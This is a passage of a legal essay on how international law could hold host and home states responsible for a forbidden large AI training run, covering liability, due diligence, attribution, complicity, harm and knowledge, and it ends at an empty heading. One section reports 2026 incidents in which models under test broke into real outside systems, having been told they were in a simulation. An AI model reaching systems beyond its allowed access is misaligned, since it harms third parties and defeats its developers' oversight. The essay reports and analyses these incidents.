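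Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers similar tools for AI harms that cross borders. Tran borrows principles such as strict liability, pooled risk and liability channelling, which directs all claims to one party, from compensation schemes including those for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents. Nuclear law directs claims to the plant's operator, so a rule copied from it would more naturally place liability on the AI company or the cloud provider than on the host state.

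Strict liability would do little about the run itself. When the company passes 10^24 FLOP on the thirtieth day, it has not yet harmed anyone or damaged any property, so A owes nothing under a definition of damage like the one in the space convention. A would become liable only if someone later used the model to cause such damage, for example by shutting down hospitals in C and killing patients. C would then have to trace the deaths to that model. A model may be harder to trace than the debris from Cosmos 954, one fragment of which had Cyrillic lettering and was acknowledged by Soviet officials as theirs. Copies of a model could be running in a dozen countries, and the attackers may have retrained theirs or combined it with other tools.

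Liability does the least to prevent the worst outcomes. Those outcomes might leave nobody to claim compensation, and even a much smaller disaster could cost more than A could ever pay. If paying $100 billion would bankrupt a government, liability gives it no more reason to prevent $10 trillion of damage than to prevent $100 billion.

Strict liability is also unfair to small hosts. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the 58-day run earns the cloud provider about $2.8 million. If a quarter of that is profit and A taxes profits at 20%, A's treasury receives about $140,000 in return for covering any damage the model does to other countries. A poor host might be unable to hire experts to inspect its customers or to insist that they buy insurance, as a rich host could, but it would owe the same damages. Many such countries would probably refuse to join an agreement on these terms, and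 staying out would make them more attractive to companies looking for a host outside it. Strict liability for space launches was easier to accept in 1972, when few states had launch sites and most of those were launching their own rockets.

Strict liability with a cap would be fairer. As ITLOS noted, treaties on nuclear energy and oil pollution combine strict liability with limits on the amount. A training agreement could require a fixed sum from the host, insurance from the company and a common fund for the rest. Victims of a moderate accident would be better off than under a due diligence rule because they could recover without proving what A's officials had failed to do.

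### Due diligence as a secondary rule

Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes a different change, which would keep care as the test but move it into the secondary rules. Lawyers would then no longer have to look for a standard of care in each treaty or custom.

The proposal has some history. The ILC treated due diligence as a possible secondary rule in its early work on state responsibility. It collected examples of state practice, including an instruction to British consular officers that Britain's minister passed to the American ambassador in Mexico City in 1913. The instruction said that Britain did not hold a government liable for damage by insurgents beyond its control unless that government was "negligent and might have prevented the damage arising". This reads like a general rule about private violence.

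The 2001 Articles contain no such provision. Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that lawyers could construct one by extrapolating from existing rules, studying how due diligence works in them and restating it as a general rule. The ILC used this method for several of the other articles. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes this for future practice and does not claim that it is already law.

The change for A would be smaller than it sounds, because C would still need a primary rule that prohibits the run or obliges A to prevent it. The proposal could matter more once A has joined the agreement. If A's lack of care made the company's run count as A's own act, A would be responsible for the run and its consequences, not only for failing to inspect. A careful host would still owe nothing, which is the main difference from strict liability.

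Under Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. A chapter in *Due Diligence Obligations in International Law* (2022) argues that the ILC was wrong to treat the event as a secondary rule, and that this confused the relationship between prevention and due diligence. The criticism would matter if A ignored three warnings and the company happened to stop at 9×10^23 FLOP. A may then have breached nothing under Article 14(3), because the event it had to prevent never happened, but it would already have breached a pure duty of care.

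### The home state as sponsor

The argument for starting with State B is largely practical. The company's managers and bank accounts are in B, and it has to obey B's courts wherever it rents chips. B may also be the only government able to see the whole run. If the company trains for 12 days in each of five countries, each hosts about 4×10^23 FLOP, less than half the limit, but B can demand the company's complete records and add up the total.

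Deep-sea mining offers the most developed legal model. No state owns the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the Area. A private company may mine there only if a state sponsors it, normally the state of its nationality. Nauru, a Pacific island country of about 10,000 people, had agreed to sponsor a company. Nauru's fear that it could not pay for a serious accident led to the request for the 2011 opinion.

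The ITLOS seabed chamber rejected strict liability for sponsoring states and treated the duty to "ensure" that a company obeys the mining rules as a middle course. It considered it unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by people under its jurisdiction, but unsatisfactory to let the state rely on the principle that private conduct is not its own. A sponsoring state must therefore have laws, regulations and administrative measures that are reasonably appropriate for securing compliance. A contract with the company is not enough, partly because outsiders may be unable to see it and check whether the state has met its obligations.

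The care a sponsor owes increases with the risk and has to keep up with technology, as in the ILC's 2001 articles on transboundary harm. Exploring for minerals is riskier than prospecting, and extracting them is riskier still, so a sponsor must supervise each stage more closely than the one before. On this reasoning, B would have to supervise a run close to 10^24 FLOP more closely than a small experiment, and revise its rules when better algorithms produced more capable models from the same amount of computing.

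The chamber held that the general rules on responsibility and liability apply equally to developing and developed sponsoring states, so Nauru got no lighter duty. Otherwise, companies from rich countries might set up subsidiaries in poorer ones "in the hope of being subjected to less burdensome regulations and controls", and sponsoring states "of convenience" would spread. The precautionary approach may still require more of a developed state. According to ITLOS, this depends on the state's scientific knowledge and technical capability in the relevant field. A state whose AI regulator has no engineers could rely on that passage, but a state with no AI law at all probably could not.

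Under the mining rules, a sponsor pays only if its own failure caused the damage, and the claimant must prove that it did. If the sponsor was careful and the company cannot pay in full, part of the loss goes uncompensated. The chamber acknowledged this gap and suggested a trust fund. It also noted that the requirement of damage is specific to the mining rules. Under customary law, a state can be responsible for a breach that causes no material damage. If B had a duty to supervise the company, it could therefore be in breach even if the model never hurt anyone.

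The opinion is good authority for what B's duty should contain, but not for the claim that B's responsibility comes before A's. The deep seabed has no host state, so the chamber had no host to rank the sponsor against. A sponsor also signs a certificate in which it assumes responsibility, and B has signed nothing similar for its AI company. Outside such treaties, it is doubtful that home states must control their companies abroad. The commentary on the UN's 2011 guiding principles on business and human rights says human rights law does not generally require this.

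### Flag states and foreign fishing boats

Illegal fishing in coastal waters is closer to the AI example, because the coastal state has authority over the place and the flag state, which registered the boat, has authority over the operator. In 2013 a fisheries commission of seven West African states asked the full tribunal about foreign boats that fished illegally in their exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state can board and arrest boats there.

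In its advisory opinion, ITLOS (2015) held that flag states must exercise due diligence to prevent their boats from fishing illegally in these zones. When another state reports a violation, the flag state must investigate, take any necessary action to remedy it, and tell the reporting state what it has done. Its penalties must be heavy enough to deter violations and remove the profit from them. A flag state that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable. Liability depends on the flag state's own lack of care, regardless of the number of violations.

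An equivalent rule for AI would give C a useful procedure. If C sent B evidence about the run in its second week, B would have to open an inquiry and report back. B would breach the rule by ignoring the evidence, even if C could not yet show how many operations the company had performed. The duty to investigate comes from the law of the sea convention's article on ships, so a training agreement would need its own version.

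The 2015 opinion gives little support to the idea that the home state is primarily responsible. ITLOS placed the "primary responsibility" for preventing illegal fishing on the coastal state, whose position resembles A's, and added that this does not release other states from their obligations. Supporters of the home-state view could reply that the coastal state has this responsibility because the convention gives it special rights over the fish. The coastal state loses out when foreign boats take those fish, so it has a strong reason to patrol. By contrast, A earns money from the training run, while other countries bear much of the risk.

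That difference is real and shows why A might neglect its duty, but it doesn't justify giving A a lesser one. The ILC's commentary on its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm also favors starting with the host. It treats territory as the dominant basis of jurisdiction and gives territorial jurisdiction priority when two states have competing authority over an activity.

### Is a cheap host a flag of convenience?

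Shipowners often register vessels in countries they have little other connection to, because doing so saves them money on taxes, wages and regulation. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the three largest registries. A country with cheap electricity and a government that asks few questions could attract AI companies for similar reasons. It would earn money from these foreign companies and worry that stricter rules would send them elsewhere.

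That worry would be reasonable, because a training run is easy to move. Engineers regularly save a model's state during training. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the saved files take up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in under 15 minutes. Transferring the training data might take several hours. If the company had already rented chips in another country, it could resume training there within a day.

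But A has far more practical control than most flag states. A ship may never visit the country where its owner registered it, and Liberia cannot easily inspect a boat off the coast of Senegal. In the example, A's police can enter the building where the chips are, and A can cut off the electricity, so A has less excuse for doing nothing.

The comparison may fit the home state better than the host. A company that wants to avoid supervision can incorporate a subsidiary in State D, which has no AI regulator, and keep directing the work from B. The mining rules can require two sponsors when one state or its nationals control a company that has another state's nationality. ITLOS held that these sponsors are jointly and severally liable unless the mining regulations provide otherwise. The draft training agreement's phrase "within its jurisdiction" probably covers both B and D, but an express rule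 for the states of incorporation and management would be safer.

### When the home government is behind the run

If B's government instructed, directed or controlled the company in carrying out the run, Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility attributes the run to B.

Instructions are the simpler ground for attribution. If a ministry in B tells the company to train the model in A because inspectors are watching the data centers at home, the run is B's own act. If B is a party to the draft agreement, it has then broken its absolute promise not to conduct such training, and its careful regulation of private companies is no defense.

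Control is harder to prove. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the ICJ accepted that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. But it did not attribute their abuses to the United States, because the evidence did not show effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The court applied the same test in the Bosnian Genocide case in 2007. So B's government would not be responsible for the run merely because it owned 60% of the company, paid for the chips and appointed the chairman. C would need evidence that officials directed this particular run, such as an order setting its size or timetable.

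If B's armed forces do the training themselves, C does not need Article 8, because armed forces are an organ of the state. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a state can incur responsibility while developing or acquiring a military system if it fails to ensure that the system complies with the state's international obligations. On this view, C could complain before B had deployed anything, but would still have to name the obligation that the system was likely to violate.

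When B's government directs the training run, A may be complicit under Article 16 if it knowingly helped. But Article 16 also requires that the act would be wrongful if A had done it itself, so a host that never joined the agreement is not complicit unless some other rule binds both states. The article covers only help given to another state, so it does not apply to a host that helps a purely private company.

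The knowledge requirement is demanding. The ILC's commentary adds that the assisting state must intend its help to facilitate the wrongful act, and lawyers disagree about whether this requires an actual purpose or only knowledge of what the other state is doing. On either reading, A is not complicit merely because it should have known, though a duty of due diligence may require only that. Suppose A's state-owned utility supplies extra power to the data center. If officials believe the power is for an ordinary commercial customer, A is not complicit, even if that belief is foolish. A probably is complicit if B's ambassador has told them about the training run and its size, and they connect the supply to make the run possible.

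Complicity also requires actual help. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the ICJ distinguished complicity, which involves a positive act, from failure to prevent, which is an omission. If A's officials only failed to act, C would have to rely on A's duty of due diligence.

### When both states are responsible

C can invoke the responsibility of both A and B. In most cases they will have committed separate wrongs, since A failed to police the data center and B failed to supervise the company. If they are responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 47 still allows C to invoke the responsibility of each, though C cannot recover more than its loss.

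Suppose A and B have both joined the draft agreement. Leaving aside the duty to report a run in advance, which ignorance probably would not excuse, the likely results are:

| Facts | Host state A | Home state B |
|---|---|---|
| The company hid the run from competent regulators in both countries | Probably not responsible | Probably not responsible |
| C warned both governments, and neither investigated | Responsible for its own inaction | Responsible for its own inaction |
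| B's ministry ordered the run, and A had good controls but did not discover it | Probably not responsible | Responsible for the run itself |
| B's ministry ordered the run, and A's officials knowingly supplied power for it | Responsible for assisting B and for not stopping the run | Responsible for the run itself |

It is less clear how the two states should share the cost of any damage. In Corfu Channel, the ICJ ordered Albania to pay for the ships and the sailors, with no reduction for the role of whoever laid the mines. This suggests that A could not reduce what it owed C by blaming B. The company's liability is separate from either state's, but ITLOS held that a sponsoring state owes no reparation once the seabed mining company has paid for the actual damage.

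The Liability Convention has a clearer rule for two states whose space objects collide and injure a third state. If both are liable, the third state can recover the full amount from either. The two then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish each state's share of the fault. With a similar clause in a training agreement, C could be paid before A and B agreed on who was more to blame. Before the cloud provider rented out the chips, A would also have good reason to ask B to confirm in writing that it was supervising the company.

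## Whether training a model counts as harm to other states

State C can rely on a duty to prevent harm only if it can identify the harm State A should have prevented. A can reply that the training took place in one building, where 1,000 chips changed the numbers in a file for 58 days, and that nothing happened in C.

### The case that nothing has happened yet

A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, software measures the errors in the model's output, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce them, and repeats this many thousands of times. The chips that run the software use power, and smoke from the power station that supplies them could drift across a border. But the smoke would be the same if the chips used that power to forecast the weather, and proposed limits on training, such as 10^24 FLOP, are not meant to reduce smoke.

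The harm that people fear would come after training, when a customer could use the model to attack hospitals, a thief could copy it, or its developers could lose control of it. By then the model may have left State A, and the attacker may be in a country that had nothing to do with the training. State A can add that the same model might help to design medicines, and that the company could still delete it.

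This objection is strong for misuse and theft, because someone else's decision comes between the training and the injury. It is weaker for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model itself rather than an outsider's decision.

### What the ILC's articles on prevention cover

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) are the fullest general statement of a state's duty to prevent cross-border harm. Article 1 limits them to activities that international law does not prohibit, that take place in a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control, and that risk causing significant harm to another state through their "physical consequences".

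The training run meets the territorial condition because the chips are in A. If A has stayed out of the training agreement, the run also meets the lawfulness condition, because nothing forbids A to allow it. If A has joined, C has a better claim under the agreement itself. Sreenivasa Rao Pemmaraju, the ILC's last special rapporteur on the subject, recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the Commission understood violations of an agreed prohibition to fall under the law of state responsibility.

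The physical condition is the main obstacle for C. The Commission adopted it to keep the project manageable, and in particular to exclude harm from states' monetary and socio-economic policies. It illustrated the kind of link it had in mind with a weapons depot. The articles do not treat war as a consequence of storing weapons, because storage does not mean that anyone will use them in a war. But the articles can cover the risk that the depot blows up, because that risk comes from the explosives themselves.

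A finished model on a server is in some ways like the depot. The risk that a criminal will use it corresponds to the risk of war, which falls outside the articles, while the risk of losing control of it is more like the risk of an explosion. However, the commentary also requires the consequences to flow from a physical quality of the activity. Any danger from a model comes from what it can work out and do, rather than from a physical quality such as the chemistry of explosives. A court might still think a model out of control was closer to a burst dam than to a rise in interest rates. But the articles as written probably do not cover a training run, so C would have to argue, as Coco and Dias do, that customary law is wider.

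Article 2 defines "harm" as harm to persons, property or the environment. This excludes lost military or commercial advantage, although rivalry is one reason governments might want to limit each other's training.

The Commission defined risk and harm together, as the combined effect of an accident's probability and the size of its impact. A low probability of disaster meets the threshold, but a very low probability of merely significant harm does not. The Commission wanted a threshold that would not cover "virtually any activity". A would have no duty if a model had one chance in 100,000 of putting a few foreign factories out of action for a day, but it might have one if the model had the same chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe and C could support the figure.

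To be "significant", harm must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry, property or agriculture, measurable by factual and objective standards. C's alarm about the run would not be enough. But the International Law Commission accepted that significance also involves a value judgment, which can change as scientific knowledge does. A limit that most states had ratified would be some evidence that governments had come to regard large training runs as a serious matter.

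Risk is also judged objectively, by what a properly informed observer would have appreciated at the time. A therefore cannot excuse itself by saying it underestimated the danger, and C cannot prove a risk merely by showing that harm eventually occurred. The assessment can change during the life of a project, as in the commentary's example of a perfectly safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. New research on what models of a certain size can do might likewise change the assessment of a data center that A approved years earlier.

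### Duties that apply before any damage

Supporters of a prevention duty reply that A confuses preventing harm with paying for it. The ILC's articles deal with the period before damage occurs, partly because compensation often cannot restore what an accident has destroyed. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first rapporteur, wrote in 1983 that a state in whose territory a danger arises "owes other States a duty to contain that danger". On this view, A has a duty to contain the danger even though nobody in C has suffered yet.

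The Commission was slow to accept what this implied. Quentin-Baxter's own outline said that failing to take preventive steps would not in itself give another state a right of action. Pemmaraju reports that Julio Barbosa, who succeeded Quentin-Baxter in 1985, proposed deleting that provision but would have given the affected state redress only if the failure led to harm. The 2001 commentary goes further and says that a state could be responsible for failing to carry out its duty of prevention, even though the activity itself remains lawful.

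The ICJ's climate opinion also moved away from requiring harm, at least for the environment, stating that a failure to protect the climate may be wrongful "whether that act causes harm or not". In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the legal scholar Jutta Brunnée reads this as correcting earlier judgments, which had seemed to make harm a condition of breach.

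### The parallel with solar geoengineering

Lawyers have already worked through a similar problem with solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space. In the most discussed version, aircraft would continually spray fine particles into the stratosphere. This might reduce warming, but it could also disrupt monsoons and damage the ozone layer, and temperatures would jump if the spraying stopped. No state has deployed it, so any legal limit has to apply before anyone is harmed.

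Suppose a company from B wants to fly the aircraft from an airfield in A. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, describes three ways to read A's duty:

- States must give up a technology for as long as they cannot exclude cross-border harm with certainty. A would have to ground the aircraft.
- States may allow the technology if it meets legal safeguards. The ILC's non-binding guidelines of 2021 on protecting the atmosphere call for caution, full disclosure and an environmental impact assessment.
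- States may accept that some harm will occur, and need only take reasonable steps to reduce it, beginning with an assessment.

The strictest reading is hard to defend when applied to a training run instead of aircraft. Nobody can be certain that a large model will never cause harm abroad, or even many models far below 10^24 FLOP, so A would have to close most of its AI industry. Sulyok cites the European Union's ban on certain AI practices as a precedent for this approach, but that ban concerns particular uses of AI, not the amount of computing that goes into a model. The reading based on safeguards is more workable. A could require an assessment before the run, disclosure of the company's plans and precautions against theft, without necessarily prohibiting a run of 2×10^24 FLOP.

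Sulyok rejects the weakest reading because it would reduce prevention to dealing with side effects. That objection seems right for harm that a state knowingly accepts, though even the weakest reading requires A to act before the aircraft take off. Sulyok also acknowledges that no judgment has yet found a breach of the preventive duty without material harm. Several participants in the climate proceedings, including Vanuatu and the African Union, argued that the risk from geoengineering could itself be a breach, according to CILJ's *The ICJ's Caution Regarding Precaution*, but the court did not take up the suggestion. Jan McDonald, an environmental lawyer at the University of Tasmania, told SRM360, an information site on geoengineering, that the opinion does not specifically mention the technology. McDonald thinks its reasoning still applies, and that states should obtain the science they need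 to judge how probable and serious the risks are.

One weakness in the parallel favors A. Once the particles are in the stratosphere, they affect the weather without any further human decision. Training looks more like building the aircraft that releases them, and Sulyok leaves open whether research requires as much care as deployment.

But one difference favors C. A can ground a fleet of aircraft at any time before it takes off, and nobody can copy the fleet overnight. The company can send a finished model abroad in minutes, after which A has no practical way to recall it. If A has any duty to prevent what the model might later do, training may well be its last good opportunity to perform that duty.

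Sulyok also points out that states cannot use a treaty among themselves to remove the protection that customary international law gives to states outside it. If the parties to a training agreement accepted runs below 10^24 FLOP, a non-party harmed by one of those runs would keep whatever claim it already had.

### What happened during testing in 2026

A model can act outside the data center before anybody releases it, contrary to what A's objection assumes. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026), the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered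 real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and *The Indian Express* in September.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and now runs its frontier training without live internet access.

These incidents weaken the argument that somebody must misuse or steal a model before it can affect anyone outside. The models affected outsiders' computers while the developer was still in charge. The incidents also make it harder for a host state to call such effects unforeseeable, because a properly informed observer in December 2026 knows that a model under development can act on outside systems if it has a connection to them.

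The break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google are much weaker evidence that training itself is harmful, because they happened while the companies were testing models, not while chips were adjusting parameters. The line between testing and training is not sharp, since developers now do part of their training by letting a model carry out tasks, such as writing and running code, and rewarding good results. OpenAI's pause covered training as well as evaluation. But gaining internet access does not in itself damage anything, and a break-in at a few companies might not amount to significant harm between states. It would be a cross-border matter only if the computers broken into were in another country.

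These incidents also did not depend on a particular number of operations. The danger came from a network connection, and a host could reduce it by requiring companies to isolate models during training and testing. The incidents therefore support a duty on A to require containment. They are weak evidence that a well-isolated run of 2×10^24 FLOP harms C, or that a badly isolated run of half the permitted size does not.

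### When the run itself is the forbidden event

An agreement that bans the training run makes most of this argument unnecessary. Damage is not a general condition of state responsibility, and whether C has to prove any depends on which obligation A broke. If states promise to pass a uniform law and one of them fails to do so, the others can complain without showing that they lost anything. The rules in the Treaty of Washington required Britain to prevent the Alabama from leaving Liverpool, although it had not yet sunk any ships. A promise not to permit runs above 10^24 FLOP would work the same way.

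The choice of event also determines when A is in breach, because Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility dates the breach from the event. The breach then lasts for as long as the event continues. Suppose A ignored several clear warnings before the run reached the limit. The results differ as follows:

| What happens | If A had to prevent the run | If A had to prevent later damage |
|---|---|---|
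| The company gives up after 40 days | Breach from day 30, lasting about 11 days | No breach |
| The run finishes, and the company deletes the model unused | Breach from day 30 to day 58 | No breach |
| The run finishes, and a year later someone uses a copy to shut down hospitals in C | Breach from day 30 to day 58 | Breach when the hospitals shut down |

If the duty concerns damage, the whole training run is only preparation. The ICJ distinguished preparation from the wrongful act itself in 1997, in a dispute over the Danube. Czechoslovakia had spent about a year building works on its own territory to divert the river, and the court held that it committed the wrongful act only when it diverted the river, because until then it could have abandoned the project. A could similarly argue that the company might still delete its model. If the duty concerns the run, buying the chips and loading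 the data are preparation, and the wrong begins on the thirtieth day.

The ICJ applied Article 14(3) strictly in the Bosnian Genocide case. It held that a state's duty to prevent genocide arises as soon as the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, but that the state breaches the duty "only if genocide was actually committed". Longobardo, in *Is the Duty to Prevent Genocide an Obligation of Result*, finds this inconsistent because the court had just called the duty one of conduct, and a state's conduct is equally careless whether or not genocide follows. On Longobardo's view, the genocide only explains why another state would sue. James Crawford, the ILC's last rapporteur on state responsibility, accepted the court's conclusion, but to do so he had to argue that the duty was not one of diligent conduct.

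The court's statement in the climate opinion is closer to Longobardo's position. If that statement applied to AI, C could complain as soon as A ignored the warnings, even if the duty was ultimately about damage. But C would first have to show that a customary duty of prevention covers training. The Bosnian Genocide judgment is also a serious obstacle where a treaty uses the word "prevent" and names an event.

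The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues names more than one event that C could invoke. C would do better to rely on the training run itself, under Article IV, than on the development of superintelligence, under Article I, because the run in the example may never produce superintelligence.

Timing also matters if the agreement ends. A state can breach an obligation only while bound by it, but it remains responsible for an earlier breach after the obligation ends. In the Rainbow Warrior arbitration, France had failed to keep two of its agents on a Pacific island for three years, as it had promised New Zealand. It remained responsible after the three years had run out. Suppose A withdraws from the training agreement six months after the run, and the attack on C's hospitals comes six months after that. If A's duty was to prevent the run, C can still hold A responsible for the breach that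 began on the thirtieth day. If A's duty was only to prevent damage, then on a literal reading of Article 14(3), A never breached the agreement, because it was no longer bound when the damage occurred.

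## What the host state must have known

No court is likely to blame State A for failing to stop a training run it had no means of knowing about. It is harder to judge a government that did not know but would have found out if it had paid attention. The Alabama and Corfu Channel disputes did not settle the point, because Britain had received repeated warnings and the judges inferred that Albania knew about the mines. The ICJ has come closer to settling it in four later cases, about gunrunning, rebel bases, genocide and terrorist financing.

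### The cluster, the training and the size of the run

A's officials could know that a large cluster exists without knowing that a customer is using it for training. They could also know about the training without knowing that it will exceed the limit.

In the example of the 1,000 rented chips, the state can learn from the building permit and the electricity contract that a data center exists, and perhaps roughly how big it is, but not what the customers are doing. They could be using the chips to answer questions from the public with a finished model, which uses a lot of electricity but involves no training.

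If officials learn that the customer is training a model, they can estimate the size of the run from the number of chips and the length of the rental. Even at half the assumed efficiency, a single run that occupied all the chips for 58 days would almost reach the limit:

1,000 chips × 990 trillion operations per second × 20% × 5.01 million seconds ≈ 9.9×10^23 FLOP

A competent team would normally do better than 20%, so a rental of this length for a single run is a strong sign that the run will exceed 10^24 FLOP. But the customer might instead be running 100 separate experiments of 2×10^22 FLOP each, which would use as much computing in total without any of them coming near the limit.

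The size of the run matters less if A has joined the draft agreement, which requires approval for runs of 10^22 FLOP or more. The run passes that threshold on its first day. Officials therefore know enough to act if they know that the customer has used all 1,000 chips on one run for a whole day without approval.

Timing is also a difficulty, because at the end of the second week even a perfect count would put the total at about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, less than half the limit. At that stage A can know only what the company plans or is likely to do. If A has a duty to prevent runs above 10^24, knowledge of a risk must therefore be enough to trigger it, because A could not be certain until the run had passed the limit.

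### Nicaragua and Zaire: activities in remote territory

In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the United States tried to justify its use of force partly by accusing Nicaragua of sending weapons to rebels in El Salvador. The International Court of Justice found that some weapons had passed through Nicaragua until early 1981, but did not find the government responsible for this (paragraph 160). It repeated the Corfu Channel rule that a state's control over its territory does not prove that the state knew what others were doing there (paragraph 155).

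The court also noted that if weapons were still getting through, El Salvador, Honduras and the United States had all failed to stop them, despite extensive US surveillance equipment in the region. It thought it unreasonable to demand "a higher degree of diligence" from Nicaragua than those three states had achieved together (paragraph 157). Nicaragua's foreign minister had said that the border with Honduras ran 530 kilometers, mostly through mountains or jungle, and that his government lacked modern detection equipment. The court said that small-scale smuggling in such terrain "may very well be pursued unbeknown to the territorial government" (paragraph 158).

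A could make the same argument if the intelligence services of State C, which complains about the run, were better equipped than A's regulators and also failed to notice it. But El Salvador and Honduras could patrol their own side of the smuggling routes, whereas C cannot send inspectors into a building in A. C's failure to detect the run is therefore weak evidence of what A could have detected. The judges were also deciding whether the United States was justified in using force, and had not been asked whether Nicaragua had breached its duty of due diligence. The passage is useful guidance on what a court may infer about a government's knowledge, but not a complete test of how careful a government must be.

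The judgment also bears on what C should put in a warning. In 1981 the United States complained again about the arms traffic but refused to give Nicaragua the kind of detail it had given before, because disclosure might endanger its sources. The court said it could not assess evidence that the United States would not disclose. If C tells A only that it has secret intelligence about a prohibited run somewhere in the country, C will probably have trouble proving later that A knew enough to find the run.

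Nicaragua had apparently acted on an earlier American complaint by stopping the use of an airstrip. The court took the speed of this response as a strong indication that someone had been using the airstrip to carry arms (paragraph 151). A host that quickly shuts down a suspicious training run may similarly help prove that the run took place. This risk is a poor reason to delay, since the court still declined to hold Nicaragua's government responsible for the arms.

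In the Armed Activities case, Uganda complained that Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had tolerated rebels who attacked Uganda from remote country near the border. The rebels' presence there was no secret, but the International Court of Justice (2005) found that neither government had been able to put an end to their activities, and that Zaire's inaction did not amount to toleration (paragraph 301). It concluded that Uganda's claim "fails in its entirety" (paragraph 305). Judge Pieter Kooijmans disagreed, and thought that a government with a duty of vigilance should have to show what efforts it had made.

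A state can know about an activity and still not be responsible for it if it cannot do anything about it. State A would find it hard to use this defense because its police and courts can reach the data center.

### Bosnian Genocide: knowledge of a serious risk

In the Bosnian Genocide case, the International Court of Justice (2007) held that a state must act from the moment it "learns of, or should normally have learned of" a serious risk of genocide (paragraph 431). The second half of this test covers constructive knowledge, meaning what a state would have known with reasonable care.

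An accomplice to genocide must help "with full knowledge of the facts" (paragraph 432). Bosnia could not show that anyone had told the authorities in Belgrade of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica, so the court did not find Serbia complicit. A state can breach its duty to prevent genocide while knowing less, and the court found that the authorities "could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk" of genocide once Bosnian Serb forces had decided to occupy the town (paragraph 436).

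The judges based this on several kinds of evidence. The leadership in Belgrade knew how deeply Serbs and Muslims in the region hated each other. On July 14, 1995, the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, told President Slobodan Milošević of his concern and asked for access for the UN's refugee agency. An American general, Wesley Clark, also testified that Milošević later said he had warned the Bosnian Serb commander "not to do this". Milošević denied saying this, but the court took the warning into account (paragraph 438).

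Applied to a training run, this test would be met if A knew, or should normally have known, of a serious risk that the company would break the limit. A would not need to know the exact FLOP count or be certain that the breach would happen. This test is C's best authority for relying on constructive knowledge.

C cannot assume that the test applies, however, because the court confined it to the Genocide Convention and left open whether a general duty of prevention exists (paragraph 429). Judges may be more willing to expect a government to notice signs of an approaching massacre than signs that a customer is about to exceed a computing limit. Belgrade also had close political, military and financial links with the people who carried out the killings, while A may never have heard of the company renting the chips.

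### Ukraine v. Russia: more evidence for stronger measures

The most detailed guidance comes from a case under the 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism. Ukraine complained that people in Russia were sending money to armed groups in eastern Ukraine, and that Russia had neither frozen the money nor investigated the senders. The International Court of Justice (2024) said that the amount of evidence needed to trigger a duty could differ between the convention's duties (paragraph 84).

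A state must freeze funds only when it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" that someone will use them to finance terrorism (paragraph 92). The court noted that freezing is preventive, so nobody has to prove an offense first, but it is also a serious step that restricts what owners can do with their money. By contrast, the threshold for investigating is "relatively low" (paragraph 103). A state may have to investigate a mere allegation, since an investigation is meant to find out whether the allegation is true. The information need not come from another government, but it must be credible, and a state does not have to investigate "unsubstantiated allegations" (paragraph 104).

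The court relied on largely the same documents to find that Russia had to investigate but did not have to freeze funds. Ukraine's diplomatic notes to Russia of August 12 and August 29, 2014 named individuals and identified bank accounts, bank cards and electronic wallets. The court held that these notes did not oblige Russia to freeze anything, because they described the alleged terrorist acts in "vague and highly generalized" terms and did not show that the people sending money knew what it would pay for (paragraph 97). But the notes did oblige Russia to investigate, because they summarized what the armed groups had allegedly done, named several suspects, and gave details of the accounts and of what the groups had bought with the money (paragraph 107).

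Russia objected that the notes contained little more than conclusions and that Ukraine had not answered a request for "factual data". It lost on the duty to investigate by thirteen votes to two (International Court of Justice, 2024, press release). Judge Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, whom Russia had chosen for the case, disagreed with the majority on this duty and considered the threshold too low (International Court of Justice, 2024, opinion).

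If a court used the same approach for AI training, it would require little evidence before A had to question the cloud provider, and more before A had to suspend the customer's access. Suspending a run resembles freezing funds because it interrupts something that may be lawful, but it may do less damage, since the company can resume from its saved files. At $2 per chip per hour, pausing 1,000 chips for a week would waste about $336,000 in rent. That is a real loss for an innocent company, but it is small enough that A should not need anything close to proof before suspending access.

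C's task would also be easier than Ukraine's in one respect. Financing terrorism is an offense only if the sender intends or knows that the money will pay for terrorist acts, so Ukraine needed evidence of the senders' intent or knowledge. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP depends on the amount of compute used, so if C's notice included good evidence of that amount, C would not need to explain why the company wanted the model.

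But the low threshold for investigations came from the wording of Article 9 of the convention, which covers a person who "is alleged" to have committed an offense. The draft agreement on AI training has no equivalent clause. A's lawyers would say that C was borrowing one treaty's procedure to fill a gap in another. C could answer that a duty to prevent prohibited runs would mean little if A could ignore credible reports of them. That seems right, although a court would still have to decide exactly how much evidence a report must contain.

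### What governments say about knowledge in cyberspace

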